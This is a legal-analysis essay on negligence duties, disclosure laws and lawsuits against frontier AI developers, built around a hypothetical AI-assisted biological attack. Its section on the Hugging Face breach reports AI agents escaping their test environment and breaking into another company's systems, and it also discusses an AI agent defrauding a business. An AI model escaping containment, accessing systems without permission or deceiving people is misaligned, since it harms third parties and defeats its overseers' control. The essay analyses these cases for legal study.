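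Negligence law has no such thresholds. It applies to start-ups as well as large companies, and to harm to one person as well as to 80, though a start-up may have little money to compensate victims.

Finally, the laws give the states no express power to stop a dangerous release. An attorney general can seek penalties for missing documents, misleading statements and broken promises. New York and Illinois do forbid large developers from deploying a frontier model without filing a statement and paying their share of the administrative costs, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Negligence law cannot fill this gap, because before an injury it can only deter a developer through the threat of later lawsuits. That threat deters least when the developer thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, or expects that one would bankrupt it whatever precautions it took.

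### What the laws imply about care

Each law has a clause stating that its duties add to those under other law and do not affect existing rights and remedies, so victims can still sue for negligence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead have created a safe harbour. A developer would not have been liable for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. That rule would have barred any claim against such a developer for those harms based on carelessness alone. The clauses in the enacted laws rule out this kind of automatic protection, but they do not settle whether a court may treat compliance as evidence of care.

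The victims probably cannot sue for a violation of the disclosure laws, so they would have to rely on negligence. The New York and Illinois acts expressly create no private right of action. SB 53 has no provision on suits by victims, but it allows only the attorney general to recover penalties. It also lets employees sue employers who punish them for raising safety concerns, which suggests that the legislature would have authorised suits by victims if it had wanted them. New York's act also allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. In the hypothetical case, the developer would blame the attackers.

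No operative provision in the three laws requires a developer to take reasonable care when it releases a model. The closest wording is in the opening findings of the California and New York acts. Both legislatures declared that they meant to increase transparency, but that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". Another Illinois bill contained the same sentence, but the act the state passed has no findings.

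Findings explain why a legislature acted but impose no duties, so a developer cannot be penalized for ignoring one. Courts consult them when the parties disagree about a law's purpose, and the victims could use this one if the developer argues that the legislature considered catastrophic AI risk and decided that disclosure was enough. The finding suggests otherwise, since it treats both care and transparency as necessary for safety. It also ties the amount of care to the size of the risk, as negligence law does. Another of California's findings lists biological attacks among the dangers of advanced AI, so a developer in that state would struggle to argue that nobody had thought of them.

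The finding is much less useful on the central dispute. "Due care" means reasonable care, and the developer would reply that it took due care by running the tests, disclosing the doubt and adding safeguards. The finding does not indicate whether the developer should also have delayed the release.

Similarly, the definition of catastrophic risk determines which risks a developer must plan for and report on, but not which ones it may run. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of the listed harms. They do not define "material", which ordinarily means large enough to matter. A risk can be large enough to matter and still be worth taking, so a material risk is not necessarily unreasonable.

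A developer can assess the risk of biological attack under its framework without accepting that such an attack is foreseeable, although victims' lawyers might argue otherwise. Frameworks deal with capabilities that *could* pose a catastrophic risk, and a careful company will investigate possibilities that it considers remote. The lawyers would have a better argument after an attack, because the developer has to report it as harm from a catastrophic risk, and the laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one. Victims can cite the report as an admission, but the state can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't file it. A well-advised developer would file the report and state in it that it does not accept that the attack was foreseeable. A court might also decide that "foreseeable" has a different meaning in these laws than in negligence.

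### Disclosures as evidence

Under the disclosure laws, some evidence that would otherwise stay in the developer's files becomes public before anyone sues. US courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it.

A published framework records the precautions that the company itself considered appropriate. If the company promised a second round of testing and then skipped it, a jury may well conclude that it was careless, although a company can also promise more than reasonable care requires. Other developers' frameworks show which precautions were practical at the time.

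In the hypothetical case, the model report would prove that the developer knew at release that its tests had not settled whether the model could help with biological weapons, so the developer could not later claim ignorance of the question. But the same report would be the developer's best evidence, because it shows that the company tested its model, reported the results candidly and explained what safeguards it had added.

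Incident reports could show that a developer had been warned. If attackers had got around the same safeguards in an earlier incident, victims of a later one would want to know how the developer responded. All three states exempt these reports from public-records requests, and the annual summaries they publish will be anonymous. But the exemptions apply to requests made to the government, and by their terms they do not prevent a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy in discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over relevant documents.

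When developers redact information from published documents, they must keep it for five years, which is long enough for a lawsuit over an attack fourteen months after release. This rule does not cover the underlying test results, which SB 1047 would have made developers keep. Illinois also requires a developer to keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. An independent auditor's signed finding that the company had departed from its own framework would be valuable to the victims.

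Because plaintiffs can quote a framework against the developer that wrote it, lawyers may advise developers to write as little as possible. A framework that promises "appropriate" testing and "proportionate" safeguards gives a plaintiff almost nothing to quote. The penalties for breaking a framework give developers another reason to promise little. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company can also abandon an inconvenient commitment just by publishing a new version of its policy.

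The laws partly discourage vague frameworks. New York requires detail, which gives its attorney general a basis for challenging an empty framework, and a developer that drops an important commitment has to publish its reasons, which victims can also quote. Vagueness is also risky in a negligence case because a court can consider more than whether a company kept its promises. A company that never decided which test results would be cause for concern may look more careless than one that set a threshold and narrowly missed it.

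So far, the leading developers have kept their disclosures specific. Anthropic and OpenAI both published system cards in 2026 with test scores, experts' disagreements and admissions of doubt, which victims' lawyers look for. But both companies published such details before any law required it, and plaintiffs have had little or no occasion to use them in court against a frontier developer. A large verdict based on a candid system card could lead developers to publish much shorter ones.

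## Whether developers owe a duty of care to strangers

The evidence that the disclosure laws produce will help the 80 victims only if the developer owed them a duty of care. Judges decide that question as a matter of law, often before the plaintiffs have seen any of the defendant's internal documents. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends before a jury considers whether the release was careless. The developer in the hypothetical case can argue that it owed no duty because it had no dealings with the victims, who never used its model, and because criminals inflicted the injuries.

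### The general duty

Most American courts start by presuming that a duty of care exists, which helps victims. Section 7 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, provides that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. A court may make an exception only for a whole class of cases, and only for a reason of principle or policy that it can state. The Restatement isn't binding until a court adopts it, but California has had a similar rule since 1872 in section 1714 of its Civil Code.

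Neither rule requires the injured person to be a customer. A driver owes care to pedestrians he has never met, and a brewery whose boiler explodes can be liable to neighbours who have never bought its beer. The victims' lack of any relationship with the developer is therefore a weak argument against a duty of care where the developer created the risk.

Under section 37 of the Restatement, a person who did not create a risk owes a duty of care only in special situations, including certain relationships, such as a hotel's with its guests. A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning, for example, generally has no duty to help. A developer whose model was used in an attack would therefore argue that the attackers created the danger and that the developer merely failed to stop them.

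The victims would reply that building a model and offering it to the public is conduct, and that it made the attack easier. Section 19 of the Restatement supports them, since under it conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's wrongdoing. A quarry that leaves explosives in an unlocked shed has created a risk even though a thief has to set them off. The developer's safeguards made the release less dangerous, but they do not defeat this argument, because the victims can compare the release with no release at all.

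A developer may owe strangers a duty of care because releasing the model created a risk to them. That argument is hard to sustain if the model gave attackers no more than they could have found with a search engine. It also applies better to the release than to the developer's later conduct. Victims who complain that the developer overlooked the attackers' conversations with the model and never called the police are alleging something closer to a failure to rescue.

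### California's policy factors

California's courts weigh the factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) to decide whether to make an exception to the general duty. The state's Supreme Court explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that these factors can limit a duty but not create one, so a plaintiff must first show that the defendant created the risk or had a special relationship with someone involved. The 80 victims would argue that the developer created the risk by releasing the model, and the developer would then use the factors to ask for an exemption.

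| *Rowland* factor | Side it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability of the harm | Victims | The developer tested for this very danger |
| Certainty that the plaintiffs suffered injury | Victims | Nobody disputes the deaths and injuries |
| Closeness of the connection between conduct and injury | Developer | The attackers had to plan a crime, get useful help despite the safeguards and carry it out |
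| Moral blame | Disputed | The developer was candid and added safeguards, but it controlled the model and profited from it |
| Prevention of future harm | Mostly victims | A duty gives developers a reason to take precautions |
| Burden on the defendant and consequences for the community | Developer | Fear of enormous claims could hold back a useful technology |
| Availability and cost of insurance | Unclear | Insurers have few past losses from which to price such a catastrophe |

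The aim of preventing future harm can weigh against a duty of care as well as for one. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks. A company that never runs a virology test, for example, avoids producing an inconclusive result that a plaintiff could cite. But exempting developers from any duty would be an odd response, because it would also remove a reason to act on test results.

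Courts apply the factors to a category of cases rather than to one defendant's behaviour, so the outcome depends heavily on how they define the category. Two California Supreme Court decisions illustrate this. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), the court held that companies using asbestos owed a duty to members of their workers' households, who had become ill after the workers carried fibres home on their clothes. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the court refused to impose a duty on an employer whose worker had caught COVID-19 on the job and infected his wife. It accepted that the infection was foreseeable, but held that the potential claims were so numerous that the burden on businesses and the courts would be too great.

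The developer would compare itself to the employer in *Kuciemba*. Hundreds of millions of people use its products and some of them commit crimes, so a duty to every victim of a crime in which a chatbot had some part would be very broad. The victims would ask for a narrower duty, covering only physical injury from the few kinds of catastrophe that developers already test for. That category is about as manageable as the one in *Kesner*, although a contagious pathogen would bring back part of the problem of breadth, since each victim can infect others.

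California courts have also ruled both ways on businesses whose customers or audiences injured a stranger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the broadcast had encouraged the dangerous driving. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling service, hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Apple had applied to patent technology for locking out drivers but had not used it. An appeal court still found no duty, largely because the link between the phone's design and the crash was too weak.

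The hypothetical developer falls between the two. Unlike the radio station, which encouraged people to race, it did not encourage anyone to attack. But a model that helps to solve the technical problems of making a weapon contributes far more to the harm than a phone does to a crash. A California court would therefore probably recognise a duty to people physically injured in such an attack. A duty is the default, and the developer would have to justify an exemption.

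### New York's narrower approach

In New York, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty to *her*, a rule that comes from *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards pushed a man onto a moving train, and he dropped a package of fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales, which injured Helen Palsgraf further down the platform. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the guards might have been careless towards the man but had not wronged Palsgraf, because nothing about the package suggested a danger to someone standing where she was. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to create unreasonable risks, and that courts should limit liability by asking whether the injury was too remote.

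*Palsgraf* poses little obstacle to the 80 victims' claims. A biological weapon is dangerous because it can injure almost anyone, so bystanders are the people whom the risk threatens.

*Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) is a much greater obstacle. An injured survivor and relatives of people killed with handguns sued gun makers for marketing guns so carelessly that many reached criminals. A federal jury found three manufacturers liable to the survivor. The federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether the manufacturers had owed the victims a duty, and that court said they had not.

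The court's reasons for finding no duty in Hamilton v. Beretta apply closely to AI. It held that foreseeable harm does not by itself create a duty. A defendant usually has no duty to control other people's conduct unless its relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim puts it in the best position to prevent the harm. The gun makers were several steps away from the shootings, with distributors, dealers, legal buyers and illegal sellers in between. The court also worried that the class of possible plaintiffs was very large, and it saw too little evidence that different marketing would have kept guns away from the shooters.

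A court could distinguish a developer that runs a model on its own servers from a gun maker because the developer keeps control after release. Attackers have accounts with the developer, so it can refuse their requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close their accounts. A gun maker can do nothing once the gun has left the warehouse. If the developer had instead published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it would have had no such control, and its lawyers could cite *Hamilton* with more confidence. This result is awkward, because a developer would be less likely to owe a duty if it kept less control over a dangerous product.

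The court in *Hamilton* did not rule out a duty on different facts, such as where a manufacturer knew that particular dealers were supplying criminals. Victims could also point to the finding in New York's new AI law that safety depends partly on developers taking due care, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that developers owe no duty of care. Even so, a court following New York's approach is more likely to dismiss the claim than one following California's, which favours letting a jury hear it.

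California has not rejected *Hamilton* outright. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), its Supreme Court threw out a negligence claim against the maker of guns used in a mass shooting, but it relied on a statute protecting gun makers that the legislature repealed the following year. The two states split most clearly over asbestos. New York's highest court decided in 2005 that an employer owed no duty to a worker's wife who had washed his contaminated clothes, while California found a duty on similar facts in *Kesner*.

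### Financial and emotional losses

The argument so far has been about people the attack physically injured. Courts in both states are much less willing to recognise a duty to the many people who would suffer only other kinds of loss.

In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held that the gas company owed the businesses no duty to protect them from purely economic loss. New York's highest court reached a similar result in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), after the partial collapse of an office building closed the surrounding streets and forced a delicatessen to shut for five weeks.

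Both courts worried about where liability would end, because an accident injures a limited number of people but its financial effects spread to suppliers, landlords and employees. In the hypothetical case, a hotel that lost bookings because of the attack would have no claim. A victim could recover lost wages, because they result from a physical injury, and the owner of a contaminated building could probably claim for property damage.

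The rule matters more for cyberattacks. Much of the damage that SB 1047 would have counted as critical harm might be lost business. If a carelessly released model helped criminals shut down a payment network for a week, thousands of companies could lose money without any injury or property damage. The developer might owe none of those companies a duty of care.

Under *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), a Californian can recover for emotional distress at seeing someone else injured only if they are a close relative of the victim, are present when the injury happens, and are aware of it at the time. These conditions are easier to meet after a car crash than after a biological attack, because people can inhale or swallow a pathogen without anyone noticing and fall ill days later. A mother who watched her son die in hospital might fail the test because she did not see him become infected. New York generally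 requires the relative to have been in physical danger too, and some families who were exposed together would meet that requirement.

People who were exposed but stayed healthy would also have difficulty recovering damages. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the plaintiffs feared cancer after drinking water contaminated by toxic waste. California's Supreme Court ruled that such fear normally supports a claim only if the disease is more likely than not to develop, though it relaxed that rule for defendants who act with malice or in conscious disregard of others' safety. If a city of a million people spent a month wondering whether they were infected, most would recover nothing in negligence for that fear.

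### The remedial black hole

These limits matter less when a human steals, defrauds or makes threats. A fraud victim can sue for purely financial loss because fraud is an intentional tort, and courts do not apply the same restrictions to people who do harm on purpose. If an employee commits the fraud in the course of their work, the employer is often liable too.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, upset this arrangement. Suppose that a company's agent tricks a small business into transferring $200,000. The agent is not a legal person, so it can't commit a tort for which its operator or developer could be held liable. The people at the company did not intend the fraud, and although they may have been careless, negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses. The business may therefore have no claim, even though it would have had one against the employer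 of a human who committed the same fraud. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem".

The proposal would widen the duty of care by letting people recover in negligence for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves in a way "closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing". Courts would use intentional torts and criminal law as a guide to what counts. The business in the example could claim its $200,000 if the developer had been careless. A hotel that lost bookings because an agent accidentally crashed a railway's ticketing system presumably could not recover, since carelessly crashing a system is not much like theft or fraud.

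This limit partly answers the fear of endless liability, because a fraud usually has identifiable victims, unlike the financial effects of an accident. It's less clear how courts would decide that a model's behaviour resembles an intentional wrong. Fraud depends on what the fraudster knows and intends, and lawyers would argue about what, if anything, counts as knowledge or intent in a model. Courts could judge by outward behaviour alone, but a chatbot that confidently gives false financial advice may look much the same whether one calls it deceptive or mistaken.

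Ramakrishnan also wants to borrow a malfunction doctrine from product liability. It would let a plaintiff reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves like an intentional wrongdoer. Both ideas address models that misbehave. In the hypothetical biological case, the attackers gave the instructions and the injuries are physical, so the ordinary duty already covers the main claims. The wider duty might matter to the businesses that lost money if a court thought helping someone make a weapon was analogous to a crime, since a person who knowingly coached the attackers would be an accomplice. But that reading could bring back the open-ended claims that the rule on economic loss is meant to prevent.

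### What the chatbot lawsuits have established

American courts have started to hear tort claims about general-purpose AI, though none about the kind of catastrophe considered here. By early September 2026, people had filed more than 30 suits over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, not counting a new batch of complaints, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

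The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son took his own life. Her claims included negligence, product liability and wrongful death. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of George Mason University slides, quotes the defence as arguing that the First Amendment barred the suit because it sought to punish speech, and that Garcia had not alleged any recognised legal duty.

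In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue, including negligence. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, and she held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that releasing the chatbot to the public created such a risk. The title of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) overstates the rest of her decision. She treated the app as a product only so far as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and said she was not prepared to call its output speech at that stage.

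The parties reported a settlement in January 2026, so the case will not reach a jury or an appeal court. The ruling carries limited weight elsewhere, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and other courts do not have to follow a trial judge. It also concerned a user of the product, but Florida's test does not require the victim to be a user, and its wording would fit the 80 victims fairly well.

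*Raine v. OpenAI* also concerns a user. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, allege that ChatGPT caused their son's suicide. They claim strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and unfair competition, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* page on the case. The law-firm article *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death* reports OpenAI's response that the chatbot had pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors before he used it. These arguments mostly concern breach and causation, and a company can make them while accepting that it owes its own users a duty.

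In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Of the eight suits described in the motion for coordination, five were over deaths and four alleged that OpenAI was negligent because it had broken a statute, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

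One of the coordinated cases, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, bears directly on the duty to strangers because it concerns the killing of someone other than the user whose conversations are at issue. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The bank is suing as executor of Adams's estate. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the bank's allegation that ChatGPT had convinced Soelberg that he was a warrior with a "divine purpose".

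Soelberg's own estate brought a separate suit in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He decided only that the two cases did not overlap enough to justify delaying one for the other, and did not rule on whether OpenAI may be liable.

Even a victory for the bank would not settle the hypothetical case. The bank alleges that the chatbot fed a delusion and so helped produce the motive for the killing, which makes it easy to argue that OpenAI created the danger. That argument is harder to make in the hypothetical case, where the biological attackers already wanted to kill people and used the model for technical help. But if a court ruled that OpenAI owed Adams a duty, the developer could no longer argue that it owes no duty to people who never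 used its product.

The suits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, come closer still. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. She opened a second account despite the ban (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Families, survivors, the province and the school district have brought 41 suits in California, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said that the account did not meet its threshold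 for contacting them.

These plaintiffs mainly complain that OpenAI failed to warn the police, so they need to show a special relationship. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which required psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. In a motion filed on 18 November, OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) points out that no court has applied this duty to an AI company.

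OpenAI's literal reading of *Tarasoff* has some force, since courts have built the rule around a professional who knows and treats the patient. But if the allegations are true, the evidence against OpenAI is stronger than the evidence in *Tarasoff*, because the company's own reviewers had singled out the person who later carried out the attack. The hypothetical developer knew nothing about the attackers, so the victims would have a weaker claim for failure to warn and would do better to sue over the model's release.

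The First Amendment argument is a greater threat to the victims' claims. Courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for what readers do with information. A federal appeals court made an exception in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), allowing a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book, whereas a developer that installs safeguards against attackers intends to prevent such use. The victims would do better to argue that they are suing over the release of a dangerous tool, not the expression of an opinion. Judge Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia*.

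OpenAI also wants the Tumbler Ridge cases heard in British Columbia. The plaintiffs object that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules would leave some families with very little. Victims of an attack in New York would probably try to sue a Californian developer in California for the same reason, though a California court might still apply New York's law on duty.

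Florida has gone further than other plaintiffs by bringing a negligence claim as a state. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance, fraudulent misrepresentation and deceptive trade practices. In his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI hid serious risks, suppressed internal warnings and marketed a product that encourages self-harm and violence. His office was already running a criminal investigation into conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

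Florida's broad rule on duty should help the state, but the state will still have to identify a legally recognised injury. A person hurt in a shooting has one, but it is less clear that the state can recover for that person's injury in its own negligence action. The claims for deceptive practices avoid this problem and carry penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In late September Uthmeier also asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Eight more states sued the company in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that many of their allegations echo those that states had made against Meta over social media.

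As of early December 2026, none of the pending cases against OpenAI appears to have produced a ruling on whether it owes a duty to people who never used its products. The closest is a temporary order from April, in which a San Francisco judge required OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked and hand over his chat logs after his former girlfriend said he was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Such an order preserves the situation while the case continues and does not decide whether OpenAI owed her a duty.

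### The suits over the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two lawsuits followed in California courts, and neither relies mainly on negligence.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, filed the earlier lawsuit on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, and a plaintiff can show that a practice is unlawful by showing that it violates another law. LASST chose the state's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. It alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered the systems and that OpenAI's staff caused this knowingly or through wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit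 following Hugging Face hack*).

LASST would have had a weak negligence claim, because the computers belonged to Hugging Face and LASST lost only the staff time it diverted to the incident, which is a purely economic loss. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to respond to a threat to its mission. The law does not give private plaintiffs damages, but LASST wants an injunction against unauthorised access. LASST avoids the question of duty this way, but it has to prove knowledge, which is harder than proving carelessness. OpenAI's staff may well have known that the agents were capable of such an attack without knowing that one was happening.

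California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as the right to safety or clean air. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. He also says the company admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

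Much of this reads like a negligence claim. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and describes precautions that OpenAI failed to take. But the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay civil penalties. It is not seeking compensation for an injured person. Unlike a negligence claim, a nuisance claim can address a continuing danger before it injures anyone.

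OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the breach OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a negligence case, his first point would be a weak argument against a duty of care, because if every laboratory knows about a danger, each has more reason to guard against it.

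The state's case is about testing, not release. Bonta accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but objects that it deliberately leaves them off during experiments. Good tests often require leaving safeguards off, so a developer trying to rule out a dangerous capability may itself create a danger. The general duty of care would apply to the test as well as to the later release.

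### Blaming the AI

OpenAI can't answer either suit by saying that its agents acted on their own. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The section leaves the defendant free to dispute causation and foreseeability and to argue that others were at fault. The plaintiff must also still prove the same elements. If the computer crime statute requires OpenAI to have known about the break-in, LASST has to prove that somebody at OpenAI knew, or persuade the court that what the agents "knew" counts as OpenAI's knowledge.

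In the hypothetical biological case, section 1714.46 would make little difference, since the developer would blame the attackers and not the model. The section would help someone injured by an AI agent that nobody had told to do harm, because the developer could no longer blame the agent as an independent wrongdoer. But it does not create a duty of care. A business that lost $200,000 to an AI agent's deception could stop the developer from blaming the agent and still lose its case because courts recognise no duty to protect it from purely financial loss.

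## Whether harm from an unproven capability is foreseeable

Even if a court decides that the developer owed the 80 victims a duty of care, the developer can argue that releasing the model was not negligent because it had no reason to expect the attack. None of its tests showed that the model could help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer would say that nobody can foresee harm from an undemonstrated ability, and that a company is not careless for failing to prevent something it could not foresee.

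Courts have long accepted that people are not liable for harm they could not have foreseen. Owen (2009) quotes the English judge Baron Pollock, who wrote in 1850 that no defendant should answer for consequences that no reasonable person would expect. It is also true that the tests did not show the model to be dangerous, though they did not show it to be harmless either. The argument's mistake is to treat a harm as unforeseeable until someone has proved that it can happen.

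AI developers do not seem to have answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour yet by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Ramakrishnan looked for such cases and found none. Developers plead instead that they took reasonable precautions. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing before release. A developer with inconclusive test results cannot say that its model passed, so it may be more tempted to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

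### The kind of harm

Zipursky (2009) describes how the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats foreseeability separately under three elements of a negligence claim: duty, breach and proximate cause. To decide breach, a court considers how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was. To decide proximate cause, it considers whether the harm that occurred was the kind that made the conduct careless. Neither decision requires the defendant to have foreseen exactly what happened.

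The leading case in English law is *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *Wagon Mound No. 1*, which the Privy Council in London decided on appeal from Australia. A ship, the *Wagon Mound*, had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a dock. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn when spread on water. The Privy Council held that the operator was therefore not liable for the fire, because the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The oil had also fouled the dock's slipways, but that minor and more predictable damage did not make the operator liable for the fire. Similarly, a developer is not liable for a biological attack merely because it knows its model sometimes gives bad medical advice.

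A defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if nobody could have foreseen how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the workers should have foreseen burns from a lamp, and that it did not matter that nobody could have foreseen an explosion.

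American courts often reach the same result through section 29 of the Restatement, which limits liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Under this test, someone who hands a loaded gun to a child is liable if the child shoots somebody, but not if the child drops the gun and breaks her toe. The US Supreme Court observed in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), quoted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, that proximate cause is often explained in terms of foreseeability or the scope of the risk.

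In the hypothetical case, the harm is death or injury from a biological weapon that attackers made with the model's help. The developer tested for that risk. Foreseeability does not require the developer to predict which pathogen the attackers would choose or how they would get around the safeguards. Section 29 would help the developer only if its carelessness concerned a different risk. For example, if its only mistake was to test too little for hacking, victims of a biological attack could not base their claim on that mistake.

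The attackers' crime does not make the harm unforeseeable either. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) described a lower court's ruling that even a criminal act does not break the chain of causation if the act was foreseeable and the harm among the foreseeable risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues likewise report that courts today tend to excuse a defendant only for misuse it could not have foreseen. But they add that foreseeability is pliable, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

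### Foreseeable but improbable

The developer might accept that an attack was conceivable but argue that it was very unlikely. The House of Lords' decision in *Bolton v Stone* (1951) offers some support for this argument. A cricket ball hit Bessie Stone outside her house after travelling almost 100 yards and clearing a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. The club knew this could happen, since players had hit about six balls into the road in 38 years. The judges still found no negligence, because a remote possibility of injury was not enough.

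Fifteen years later, the Privy Council limited that decision in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966), known as *The Wagon Mound No.2*. The case concerned the same fire in Sydney Harbour, but this time the owners of two damaged ships were suing. On the new evidence, the ship's engineer ought to have known that furnace oil could ignite on water, though only in very exceptional circumstances. Lord Reid held that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. The operator had no such reason and was liable, because stopping the spill would have saved money.

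The Privy Council thus treated the same fire as unforeseeable in 1961 and foreseeable in 1966. The dock's owners had little reason to prove that the fire was foreseeable, because their own men had been welding near the oil and the law then barred claims by anyone who was partly to blame. The shipowners did not have this problem. A finding of foreseeability depends on the evidence the parties bring, so a developer could defeat one group of victims and later lose to a well-prepared group over the same attack.

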